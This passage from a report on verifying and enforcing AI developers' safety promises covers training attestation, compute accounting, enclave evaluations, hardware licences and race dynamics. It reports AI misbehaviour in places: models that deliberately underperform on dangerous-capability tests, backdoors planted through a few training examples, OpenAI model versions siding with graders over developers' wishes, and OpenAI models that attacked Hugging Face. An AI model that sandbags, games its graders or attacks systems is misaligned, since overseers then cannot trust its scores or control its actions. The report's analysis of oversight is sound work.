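1 − (1 − q)ˢ.

With 24 chips, that is just over 90%. Shavit estimated that for a company with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, about 400 times smaller, would take more than 24,000 inspections a year, so the method suits only the largest runs.

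Shavit listed open problems with this design. For example, many chips already in use lacked the necessary security features, and inspectors had no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated methods for proving how a model was trained as "requires R&D".

For the compute provider in the invented example, the most useful part of such a log may be its last line, the fingerprint of the finished weights. If the log is trustworthy, an escrow agent or evaluator could use the fingerprint to confirm that it had received the model produced by the $2 billion run and not an earlier version.

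### Re-running a sample of the work

Somebody still has to check that the transcript is true. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, and the result might not match even if the transcript is true. Computers round their results, and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Different chips add in different orders, and over a long run the small differences grow.

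Short stretches of training are easier to verify. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that a verifier can reproduce a few training steps almost exactly if the developer has committed to a starting state and to the data that came next. The verifier then has to decide how much difference to attribute to rounding, and a dishonest developer could try to hide cheating within that margin.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed the margin. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights using software that fixes the order of every operation. Anyone can replay any single training step on an Nvidia chip, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and get exactly the same digits. The whole run ends in a single hash. One machine could not replay everything, so Gensyn plans to have many volunteers check a few steps each. But the fixed order slows the computation somewhat, and Gensyn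 published all of its training data and code, which a frontier developer would be unlikely to do.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that reveals much less. At every step, it records a fingerprint of the data and a compressed fingerprint of the weights, signs both and links them to the previous record. Changing the weights without changing their compressed fingerprint requires altering a great many of them at once, which makes the change easier to catch when the system replays a random sample of steps. On a model with 2 billion weights, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The same slowdown could add up to $380 million to the cost of a $2 billion frontier run, though results from such a small model are a poor guide to the real figure.

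Liu and Sharma built the system mainly to help researchers trust one another's results. To keep it fast, they assume that the trainer can't forge or alter a small scrambled program that does the signing on the trainer's own machines. That assumption may be safe enough for an academic leaderboard, but a developer with $1.5 billion at stake could put a lot of effort into breaking the program.

Any method that checks only a sample can also miss a small change. If a verifier replays each training step with 1% probability, it has a 63% chance of catching a developer that falsified 100 steps, but only about a 5% chance if the developer falsified five. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few pieces of training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Sampling is therefore better at confirming the size of a run than at showing that nothing harmful went into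 it.

A developer can also alter a model after its main training run by fine-tuning it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for checking fine-tuning. The company doing the training commits to fingerprints of its intermediate results, and the client later chooses which parts of the training to re-run inside an enclave. In the invented example, a record like this could reveal that the developer had retrained the model on day 60 of the tests.

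### Do the chip-hours add up?

A log can be accurate but incomplete. Compute accounting addresses this by requiring a developer's declared work to add up to the total capacity of its chips. For example, a developer with 10,000 chips during the 90 days of testing would have to account for 900,000 chip-days.

| Use of the chips | Chip-days |
|---|---|
| The evaluator's tests of the new model | 50,000 |
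| Serving customers with older models | 700,000 |
| Research with older models | 80,000 |
| Repairs and idle time | 40,000 |
| Unexplained | 30,000 |
| Total | 900,000 |

The verifier re-runs a sample of the declared jobs on machines that both sides trust, to confirm that the jobs are real and need about as much computing as the developer says. The developer can then argue, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts it, that there are not enough chip-hours left for a violation. For example, a run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 50,000 chips for 90 days takes 4.5 million chip-days. If only 30,000 chip-days are unexplained, that is less than 1% of what a second run of that size would need, so the developer can't have carried one out on these chips.

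The same 30,000 chip-days are plenty for secret research. If one copy of the finished model runs on eight chips, that is enough to keep about 40 copies running for the whole 90 days. Accounting that easily rules out a hidden training run might therefore miss the internal use that the developer promised to avoid.

A developer could also hide work by overstating how much computing a job needs. It might report 100,000 chip-days for a job that takes only 80,000 and use the other 20,000 for something else. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest estimating a data centre's total activity from sensors such as power meters. But they list working out how efficiently a given job could have run as an unsolved problem.

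*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead monitoring the data that enters and leaves the data centre. A device on the cables to the outside world would record hashes, or fingerprints, of all the traffic. An auditor could later pick fingerprints at random and require the developer to send the matching data to a secure facility to be checked. If the developer had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching it. The design splits the light in the optical cables so that the developer can see that the auditor receives only fingerprints, and neither side has to trust a chip supplied by the other. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

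The device could help guard against secret research, because researchers who use the model from outside the data centre need to get its answers out. But it doesn't directly prevent hidden work inside. AI agents that wrote and tested code for the next model in the same data centre might send very little out. Inspectors would also have to make sure that no other cable or transmitter carried data out of the building.

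### Testing a model that the evaluator can't see

In an attested evaluation, the developer puts its model into an enclave and the evaluator adds its questions. The enclave produces a score along with signed fingerprints of the model and the test, so the developer can't later attach the score to a different model. Keeping the questions secret from the developer also makes the score more meaningful, because it is harder to tune a model to pass questions the developer hasn't seen. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model that has already seen the questions to a student who has peeked at the exam.

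Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud for *Attestable Audits* (2025). They put a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, into an enclave and gave it 500 questions from each of three standard tests. It scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on an ordinary AI chip.

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) | Tokens per second |
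|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| The same kind of processor without an enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| AI chip without an enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

Most of the extra cost came from using an ordinary processor instead of an AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues thought a version running on AI chips with enclaves might cost as little as five times the normal amount.

By 2026, testers could use such chips. In the Gemini evaluation mentioned earlier, Google DeepMind let two outside bodies test 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models, in an enclave on a single Nvidia H100. AVERI, a non-profit institute for auditing AI, used questions on weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute brought its own questions about harmful content. *Double Blind Evals* puts the loss of computing speed at under 5%. The 2024 trial with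 Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had been only a rehearsal. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, it involved nothing confidential, only GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of questions.

Both sides had to approve the code before it ran. Each could black out secret parts, as long as software confirmed that those parts used only approved functions with no access to the network. This proved too difficult for Gemini, and *Double Blind Evals* says that "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI went ahead knowing this. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, but here Google was both the cloud company and the company being tested. A compute provider with a lot to lose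 would want someone else to run the enclave.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI graded its own run on Gemini and gave Google a confidential report, and that nobody published a score. The pilot is good evidence that the method works on a commercial model, but a relying party can't use it to judge whether Gemini is safe.

The legal agreements and the code review took the longest. A developer and an evaluator could do much of that work while the model was still training, which would leave more of the 90 days for tests. They would also need to agree on who hosts the enclave, because the host can switch it off.

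Attestation could also show that the model a customer uses is the one that was tested. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, each answer carries a signed proof that it came from the tested model. Few customers can get anything like this from a leading developer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such service, and Google rents out enclaves but doesn't offer attested answers from Gemini through its ordinary paid interface.

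### A genuine score can still mislead

No attestation can show that a model is "safe", because nobody can write that word as an exact calculation. A verifier can confirm that a model scored below 20% on a particular weapons test, but as Baker and colleagues point out, somebody still has to work out whether such a rule deals with the danger that prompted it. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. A more exact "stated standard" in the invented promise would be easier to verify, but also more likely to leave out the danger that matters.

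A model might also recognise a test of dangerous abilities and deliberately do badly on it, and the enclave would still sign the misleading score. Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this, because a model can often detect a test from the style of the questions.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, argues that outsiders should therefore examine the training run as well as the finished model. According to MINT Research's summary of the argument, Apollo expects warning signs to appear partway through training and then disappear from view before the final version, which is usually the only one outsiders test. In one experiment, Apollo gave versions of an OpenAI model a scenario about breaking a promise. An earlier version sided with whoever was grading it over the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a late version did so 87% of the time.

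Training logs could help prove that the developer had handed over the real intermediate versions and not a cleaned-up set. At present, outsiders seldom see these logs. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible. The independent investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside the scope agreed with OpenAI.

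### How soon could a provider use these tools?

Three long reports have examined how countries could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. Harack, Trager and colleagues wrote *Verification for International AI Governance* at Oxford, MIRI published *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and Baker and colleagues, several of whom work at RAND, wrote the third.

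| Report | What could start soon | What needs new equipment or research | How long it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues (2025) | Enclaves on chips that already have them | Devices that record network traffic; a neutral data centre for checks | Perhaps months for a device, a few years for a whole system |
| MIRI (2024) | Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Trusted data centres and tamper-resistant monitors | Years of research for most methods |
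| Baker and colleagues (2025) | Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Better chip security, network taps and power sensors | No date; cheats could probably get round the technical methods until research advances substantially |

The reports disagree less than the table suggests. Harack and colleagues judge that countries can't yet verify compliance with rules on what happens inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They prefer separate devices to new features inside AI chips, because chip makers would need several years to produce enough new chips and outsiders would struggle to confirm that a finished chip had no hidden functions. Baker and colleagues also think separate devices could work with existing chips. They are more cautious because many of the technologies are still unbuilt or untested against attack, and because a rival country may take much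 longer to trust a device than the months engineers need to build it.

All three are written with hostile governments in mind. A compute provider dealing with a company has an easier job, and MIRI says some of these tools would be overkill for domestic regulation. The strength of attestation depends largely on who has the chips, because researchers with physical access to current chips have defeated their protections. A developer that owns its data centre has such access, but one that rents its chips normally does not. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes another way of checking training, calls hardware attestation "an important but incomplete trust boundary".

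Some companies have begun building these systems and testing them against attack. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, says it is assembling a pilot that re-runs AI work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and taps the network between them. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the protections and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo also lists claims that these tools might one day prove. One, very close to the invented promise, is that the model a company is using for its own AI research is a specific one that has passed certain tests. A provider that could check this on every chip would know what its customer was doing on day 30.

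### Chips that nobody declared

Even a perfect record of the declared chips doesn't cover undeclared ones. On day 20 the developer could copy its weights to a data centre unknown to the verifier and do the forbidden research there, while its declared chips produced accurate, consistent logs. Cankaya and colleagues leave undeclared chips out of their design. Tracking chips from the factory, as Shavit proposes, would help with large stocks, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. To find undeclared chips, a provider would have to rely mostly on people, such as an employee who reports the second data centre.

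Attestation also only records what has already happened, so it can't prevent a breach. The developer in the example could sign every log truthfully and still release the model on day 20, leaving strong evidence that it broke its promise. Stopping the release would take a chip that blocks the model from running. Evidence can still deter a breach if a penalty, such as losing a bond, depends on it, and better records would allow a smaller bond.

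A developer that plans to break its promise may stop producing records. It could blame a software fault or a need to protect trade secrets, and such excuses are sometimes true. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do, and Baker and colleagues suggest making the refusal itself a violation. A provider would need to put that rule in the contract before training starts, along with a limit on how long a fault may last, because a developer that already has its weights has little reason to agree to such terms.

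## Could chips enforce a promise that their owner cannot withdraw?

Chips could prevent a breach, instead of just recording it, if they would not run the model until the developer had met the conditions of its promise. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct published proposal of this kind. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the paper, which builds on an idea of David "davidad" Dalrymple, one of its four authors. It is mainly about governments that distrust one another, but several of the functions it describes would suit a promise to a compute provider or a regulator.

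### A second processor in a sealed case

Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could encrypt results for particular recipients and block work that broke a set of rules. The guarantee processor's design would be public, so anyone could check it for hidden functions.

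If somebody tried to break into the enclosure, sensors would trigger a mechanism that erased the secret keys inside. The mechanism could also blow many microscopic fuses, permanently ruining the AI chip. It would be separate from the guarantee processor so nobody could set it off remotely.

To enforce a promise about the future, the enclosure probably has to be able to ruin the chip if someone tampers with it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that an enclosure that only shows signs of tampering is enough for checking past conduct, because a cheat who wants to stay hidden will be afraid to open it. But a developer that didn't mind getting caught could open such an enclosure on day 20 and use the chip anyway.

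The rules are software, so they can change after the chip leaves the factory. The guarantee processor would accept a new version only if the required parties had signed it. Those parties could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments.

### Commitments for a fixed time

In a binding commitment, the owner of a chip chooses a ruleset and accepts it for a fixed period. The owner can't revoke the ruleset during that time, and the chip can prove to others that the ruleset is in force. This meets the condition that nobody should be able to cancel a promise alone.

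In the invented example, the compute provider, which owns the chips, would place them under the commitment and rent them to the developer on those terms. Neither company could lift the rules afterwards. This would help a regulator that feared the provider might ignore a breach to keep a customer. Petrie and Aarne accept that a trusted cloud company could do much of the checking for rules within one country without special chips. The sealed enclosure is most useful when the relying party doesn't trust the company that runs the data centre.

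A commitment made before training has to last through training and testing. Suppose the developer expects to train for 120 days and test for 90, and binds the chips for 240 days to leave a margin. If training takes 170 days, the commitment will expire on day 70 of the tests.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that parties promise to renew their commitments some time before the old ones end, so that a failure to renew serves as a warning. Here, a renewal date 90 days before the end would fall on day 150 of the project. Training would still have 20 days to run, so a provider or regulator could stop it before the developer had a finished model.

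### Why permission should expire

An operating licence is a signed digital permission that a chip needs for some or all of its work. A regulator might require one only for very large training runs, or for any use of the chip. The licence lasts for a limited time, so the regulator can end the permission by not renewing it.

Sending the chip a signal to stop would be less reliable, because the owner controls what reaches the device and could block the signal. Blocking a licence renewal instead would only make the chip stop sooner. Petrie and colleagues therefore call expiry the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch.

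The chip could work without an internet connection, because its owner could deliver the licence by any route, but it would need a way to measure time. Petrie and Aarne consider a secure clock or a counter of the chip's working cycles, but an owner could get around the counter by leaving the chip idle and saving up the unused time.

A long licence delays enforcement. If the regulator renewed a 90-day licence just before it learned of a breach, the chips could run for almost another 90 days, which is about the length of the whole testing period. A seven-day licence would cut the delay to a week at most, but a failure in the regulator's systems could then stop a data centre within days. At the rent SpaceX charges Anthropic for Colossus 1, three idle days would waste about $125 million.

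The regulator could also renew a licence only after auditors received evidence that recent use followed the rules. A developer that stopped producing records would then be unable to keep using its chips, regardless of its reason for stopping. Petrie and Aarne think new firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip, might add such licences to existing chips. The protection would be weaker, because an attacker can sometimes make a chip accept forged firmware by disturbing its power supply while it checks the signature.

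When a licence or ruleset lapses, the chip could stop completely or fall back on a baseline ruleset, a restrictive set of rules that always allows some work. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights. The baseline ruleset might permit any work on a small cluster, or the use of models that the authorities had approved. In the example, the developer could keep serving customers with its older models while the new one stayed locked. Compute providers can't easily be that selective today.

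Nobody can force an owner to update a baseline ruleset, so a loophole in it could stay open for the life of the chip. The ruleset could also keep allowing the owner to run a model that later turned out to be dangerous.

### Keeping the weights on approved chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025) raise a serious objection to their own proposal in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. If only some data centres have these chips, using them to enforce rules adds little beyond using them to verify compliance, because a developer willing to break the rules openly would also be willing to move its work to ordinary chips.

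Controlled deployment partly answers this objection. The devices would encrypt a model's weights before they left the enclosure, so that only other approved devices could read the weights. Those devices would run the model only with stated safeguards, such as filters against misuse. This resembles the model locking described in escrow proposals, but adds rules about how the model runs.

This would change the developer's choice on day 20, provided the lock was in place before training started. If the weights are readable, the developer needs only a second data centre to break its promise and gain $1.5 billion. If the weights have never left the approved devices in readable form, it has to train the model again on other chips. That would cost another $2 billion, more than the breach is worth, and a second 120-day run would end after the testing period.

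The lock would fail if the model leaked even once, and Aarne and Petrie note that a thief may need to compromise only one device to extract it. They suggest testing a random sample of new devices, perhaps one in 1,000, for sabotage during manufacturing. Testing at that rate would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 0.1% chance if there were just one. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against a large secret training run on compromised chips, but a poor one against the theft of a finished model.

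### What the chips could check in the invented promise

| Part of the promise | What the devices could check or block | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days of outside testing | How much time has passed, and which tests ran on which model | Whether the tests were thorough |
| A report that the model meets the standard | Whether the evaluator signed it | Whether the model deserved it |
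| No early release | Any attempt to run the weights on an unapproved device, or for an unapproved purpose that the rules can define exactly | Whether a "test" with thousands of outside users is really a release |
| No internal research use | Any job that the evaluator hasn't signed | Whether a proposed job is testing or research |
| A fresh 90 days if the model changes | Whether the weights have changed | Whether the change is big enough to matter |

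A chip would have as much trouble as an outsider distinguishing research from testing. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches a computer system for weaknesses. The computation is the same whether the user wants to repair the system or attack it.

The chip's rules could allow only jobs that the evaluator had signed, so the chip wouldn't have to recognise research. Petrie and colleagues describe licences for individual actions that could work this way. A researcher who wanted the model to write code for its successor on day 30 would need the evaluator's signature, and the evaluator could refuse. This would be slow, because the developer's own safety staff would also need a signature for each experiment. An overworked evaluator might start signing everything, and the chips would then enforce very little.

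The devices could also enforce a promise to pause. During training, they could require regular tests for dangerous abilities and block further training if the developer skipped a test or the model scored above a limit. This would automate the if-then commitments in developers' safety frameworks and prevent the developer from reinterpreting the results. But it would work only for tests that a machine can score on its own. Petrie and colleagues say that making such tests reliable is a very difficult open problem when a developer may have trained its model to underperform.

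Limits on computing power are easier to define, but a developer could try to get round them by combining separately trained networks. For example, it could train eight networks with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and send each question to the one best suited to it. Training them would take 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, but no single network would exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than one large model, and suggest taking this workaround into account when setting limits.

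### How much of this could be built?

Dalrymple's original idea was more ambitious. The chips would enforce an internationally agreed ruleset by themselves, with no software bugs and no possibility of tampering, and would never need to report anything to an authority. Petrie and colleagues concluded that key parts of this are probably infeasible, at least at first. They are confident that some version can work, but expect early ones to have weaker security and simpler rules.

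Even a successful version would cover only the most computing-intensive AI work. Older chips and consumer graphics cards would remain outside the system, and some people would always be able to get a moderate number of them. That might be tolerable for a promise about training a frontier model, but it is a bigger problem for a promise about using one, because use takes far fewer chips.

Petrie and Aarne wanted a system ready for large-scale use by 2027. By their own estimates, a chip maker that has not already started cannot meet that date with features built into the AI chip itself. They expect changing all the leading designs to take one to four years, and the new chips to take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones at the frontier. A manufacturer that began in December 2026 would finish between about August 2030 and November 2034.

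They think a faster route would be to modify the network card, which connects an AI chip to the rest of the cluster. The modified card could act as the guarantee processor, and an outside team might be able to develop it. They propose a project costing $10–100 million, which is at most 5% of the cost of the training run in the example. Their estimates for its four parts add up to very roughly 50 to 90 person-years of work. If the parts fitted easily into existing machines, deployment could follow in two to four years.

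Some of the components exist. Nvidia sells AI chips with enclaves, open-source designs for security processors are available, and Petrie and Aarne name two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, that were already working on trustworthy records of how a model was trained. The enclosure seems further off. Gekker and colleagues judged in 2026 that a very similar device, a complete secure weight module, was probably several years from production.

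### Chip security bills check location

The US Congress is close to requiring security measures for advanced chips, but to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China rather than to enforce promises. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, which would help show whether somebody had diverted them (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

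Despite the name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. The department could also choose to accept periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections should be random, because a smuggler who expects a visit can hide the evidence.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott agreed on December 3, 2026, to let the act and two other export-control bills join the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

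In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

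The most demanding option in the bill uses signals between the chip and a computer at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply arrives after t seconds, the chip is at most

d = c × t / 2

away, where c is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. In practice, the method usually shows which country a chip is in.

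A location check would do almost nothing to enforce the invented promise, because the developer could release its model on day 20 without moving any chips from the data centre named in its contract. The act also covers only chips that leave the United States, so it wouldn't apply to a developer that trained its model there. Nvidia's reported confidence is about tracking chips, and isn't evidence that it could enforce rules about what they compute.

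The act could still help indirectly. A chip has to prove its identity before anyone can trust its reported location, and binding commitments also need chips that can do this. Petrie and colleagues expected export controls to create some of the early demand for their technology.

### Who could switch the chips off?

A location check becomes an off-switch if the chip stops working when it can't confirm where it is. The operator of the reference computer could then disable chips by not replying to them. An operating licence would give a regulator the same power more directly. In June 2026, the US government relied on Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline. If the government had controlled licences for the chips, it could have stopped the model without Anthropic's help, though perhaps only by stopping everything else on those chips too.

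Petrie and colleagues suggest several limits on this power. A chip could accept a licence from any of several governments, so it would stop only if all of them refused. A baseline ruleset could protect ordinary uses. A chip could also check its location without revealing its identity, making it harder to single out one company.

The power to change the rules is just as sensitive. In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, a small group of major governments must all sign any change. No government could rewrite the rules for its own benefit, but the one least worried about AI could block every stricter rule. Aarne and Petrie also consider majority voting. If a change needs k of n votes, it takes n − k + 1 votes to block it. With five governments and four votes needed, any two could block a rule, but four could impose one on the fifth.

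Each set of rules would expire after a few months so that owners had to install the latest version. If the governments couldn't agree on a new version, every chip could lock, and any government could use that threat to demand concessions. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority of governments extend the old rules. Some governments might then also cheat by agreeing to stricter rules in public and secretly extending the old ones for their own data centres.

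A promise between companies could have fewer signatories, but they could still make a mistake. Suppose the tests in the invented example finish on schedule on day 210 of the project, but the evaluator has lost the key it needs to sign its report. If nobody can lift the 240-day commitment early, the model stays locked for another 30 days. At the earlier figure of about $17 million a day, that would cost the developer about $500 million. The delay could do much more harm if people urgently needed the model, for example to repair software that hackers were attacking.

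The self-destructing enclosure could permanently disable chips by mistake. If false alarms during routine maintenance disabled one chip in 1,000 each year, a cluster of 50,000 chips would lose about 50 a year.

A shorter commitment would limit the damage from a bad rule, but might expire before the tests finished. The parties could instead let several outsiders jointly lift the commitment in an emergency. But the developer would then have a reason to persuade them that every delay was an emergency, much as it might pressure escrow agents.

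Petrie and colleagues think the best way to protect owners from abuse would probably be to use the devices only for verification, and perhaps for binding commitments, without forced updates. No government could then add a rule to a chip somebody already owned. But nobody could force the owner to fix a security flaw either, and a developer that found a loophole in its own commitment would have little reason to install a patch that closed it.

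## What if competitors make no matching promise?

Chips that lock one developer into a 90-day wait have no effect on its rivals. If a competitor releases a similar model on day 10, the public faces an untested model anyway, and the developer that promised to wait loses customers every day, which gives it a strong reason to look for a way out of its promise. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

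### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers finish similar models on the same day. Each can either wait 90 days for tests or race by releasing at once. The table shows one developer's profit in billions of dollars, and the other developer faces the same figures.

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 3 | 0 |
| Developer races | 4.5 | 2 |

A developer earns $1.5 billion more by racing than by waiting if its rival waits, as in the earlier example, and $2 billion more if its rival races. Both developers therefore race, and each earns $2 billion instead of the $3 billion it would have earned if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the same term for the real situation.

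A racing rival can also increase what a developer gains by breaking its promise, which means a larger bond is needed to deter a breach. If the chance of proving a breach is 60%, a bond of just over $2.5 billion deters a developer that would gain $1.5 billion from it. If the gain rises to $2 billion, the bond has to exceed $3.3 billion.

Now suppose the developers' leaders also worry about a disaster and count any untested release by either company as a loss of $2 billion. Every result then falls by $2 billion, except the one where both companies wait.

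| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 3 | −2 |
| Developer races | 2.5 | 0 |

Each developer now prefers to wait if the other waits, and to race if the other races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If q is the chance that the rival waits, waiting is better when

3q − 2(1 − q) > 2.5q, or q > 0.8.

A developer that counted the danger as a loss of $5 billion would need to be only about 36% sure that its rival would wait. Assurance is harder to get with more rivals. If four independent rivals are each 90% likely to wait, the chance that all four wait is only 66%. For that chance to pass 80%, each rival would have to be about 95% likely to wait.

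Verification alone can solve the assurance game, because each developer will wait if it has proof that the other is waiting. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that knows its rival is waiting can earn $4.5 billion by racing, so verification must be combined with something that penalises racing or makes it impossible.

Outsiders can't easily tell which game the developers are in, because that depends on how much their leaders actually mind causing a disaster. The two developers may also differ in this. If one cares and the other wants only profit, accurate monitoring will show the first that its rival is racing, and it will race too.

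### Three kinds of promise

| Promise | If the rival waits | If the rival races | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Both wait | The developer waits alone | The rival may exploit it |
| With an escape clause | Both wait | The developer waits until the clause applies, then races | Someone has to judge when it applies |
| Takes effect only when others join | Both wait, if both have joined | Nobody has to wait | It may never take effect |

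An unconditional promise can work well in an assurance game, where a rival that knows the developer will wait gets a payoff of 3 by waiting too and only 2.5 by racing. But the same promise gives a rival that wants only profit a reason to race, because it can collect $4.5 billion by doing so.

A promise to wait only if the rival waits can change even that rival's mind, because the rival would now make $2 billion by racing and $3 billion by waiting. But it must believe that the developer will notice if the rival races, and that the developer won't agree to wait and then race for the extra $1.5 billion. A conditional promise between profit-seeking companies therefore needs the same bonds, licences or locked chips as any other promise.

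An escape clause is riskier for a compute provider than a promise that never takes effect because competitors don't join. If they don't join, the provider knows before training that it has no assurance and can refuse to supply the chips. An escape clause could release the developer from its promise on day 30 of testing, when the provider has already supplied the chips.

AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices, was an early advocate of conditional promises. It recommended them for steps that are valuable if every frontier developer takes them but burdensome and ineffective if only one does. It also said that a developer should explain how it could get the assurance it needs about the others.

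People disagree about how much harm a developer does by waiting alone. Its delay keeps one untested model off the market and doesn't make a rival's model more dangerous. The harm comes later, if the developer loses the money and influence it would have used to make AI safer. That argument is convincing only if the developer is more careful than its rivals. Amodei also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so a developer that stays ahead by breaking its promise puts more pressure on everyone else.

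### Anthropic's terms on competitors

The appendix on competitors in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the two promises to delay described earlier. One applies when Anthropic is clearly in the lead, so it does not depend on assurance about rivals. The other is a conditional promise to match competitors that have strong safety measures.

That condition is about how safe competitors are, not how fast they move, so a rival that waited 90 days but guarded its weights badly would not meet it.

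Under a third term, if a competitor adopts a safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to do so. It won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

Anthropic calls these terms "necessarily high-level and limited" and expects it will often lack the information to know whether they apply. It will then use its own judgement, so a rival deciding whether to wait couldn't predict what Anthropic would do. According to the policy, though, developers in a shared regime would not have to treat one another as potential thieves of their weights, which could make the necessary security cheaper.

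In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm on AI's effects on society, considered a world with systems that let developers verify whether others had slowed down. It expected that Anthropic would then "slow down or temporarily pause" if its leading rivals verifiably did the same.

Lawfare described this as a leading company saying it was prepared to halt its most lucrative work if competitors did the same. The Institute's wording is weaker because it is a prediction of what Anthropic would do, and it depends on systems that don't exist. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he favours slowing down. A rival would therefore be unwise to count on Anthropic to pause completely.

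The Institute says a credible pause would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check the others. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. The Institute warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" because a developer that cheated could inherit the lead. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Verification could still help, because if the others discover the cheating quickly and resume work, the cheater's lead will be small.

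### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

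The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reported 1,224 signatures the next day, and Willison (2026) gives a later figure of 1,324. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In an early count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, Andrew Trask estimated that 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed. SpaceX's AI lab was notably absent.

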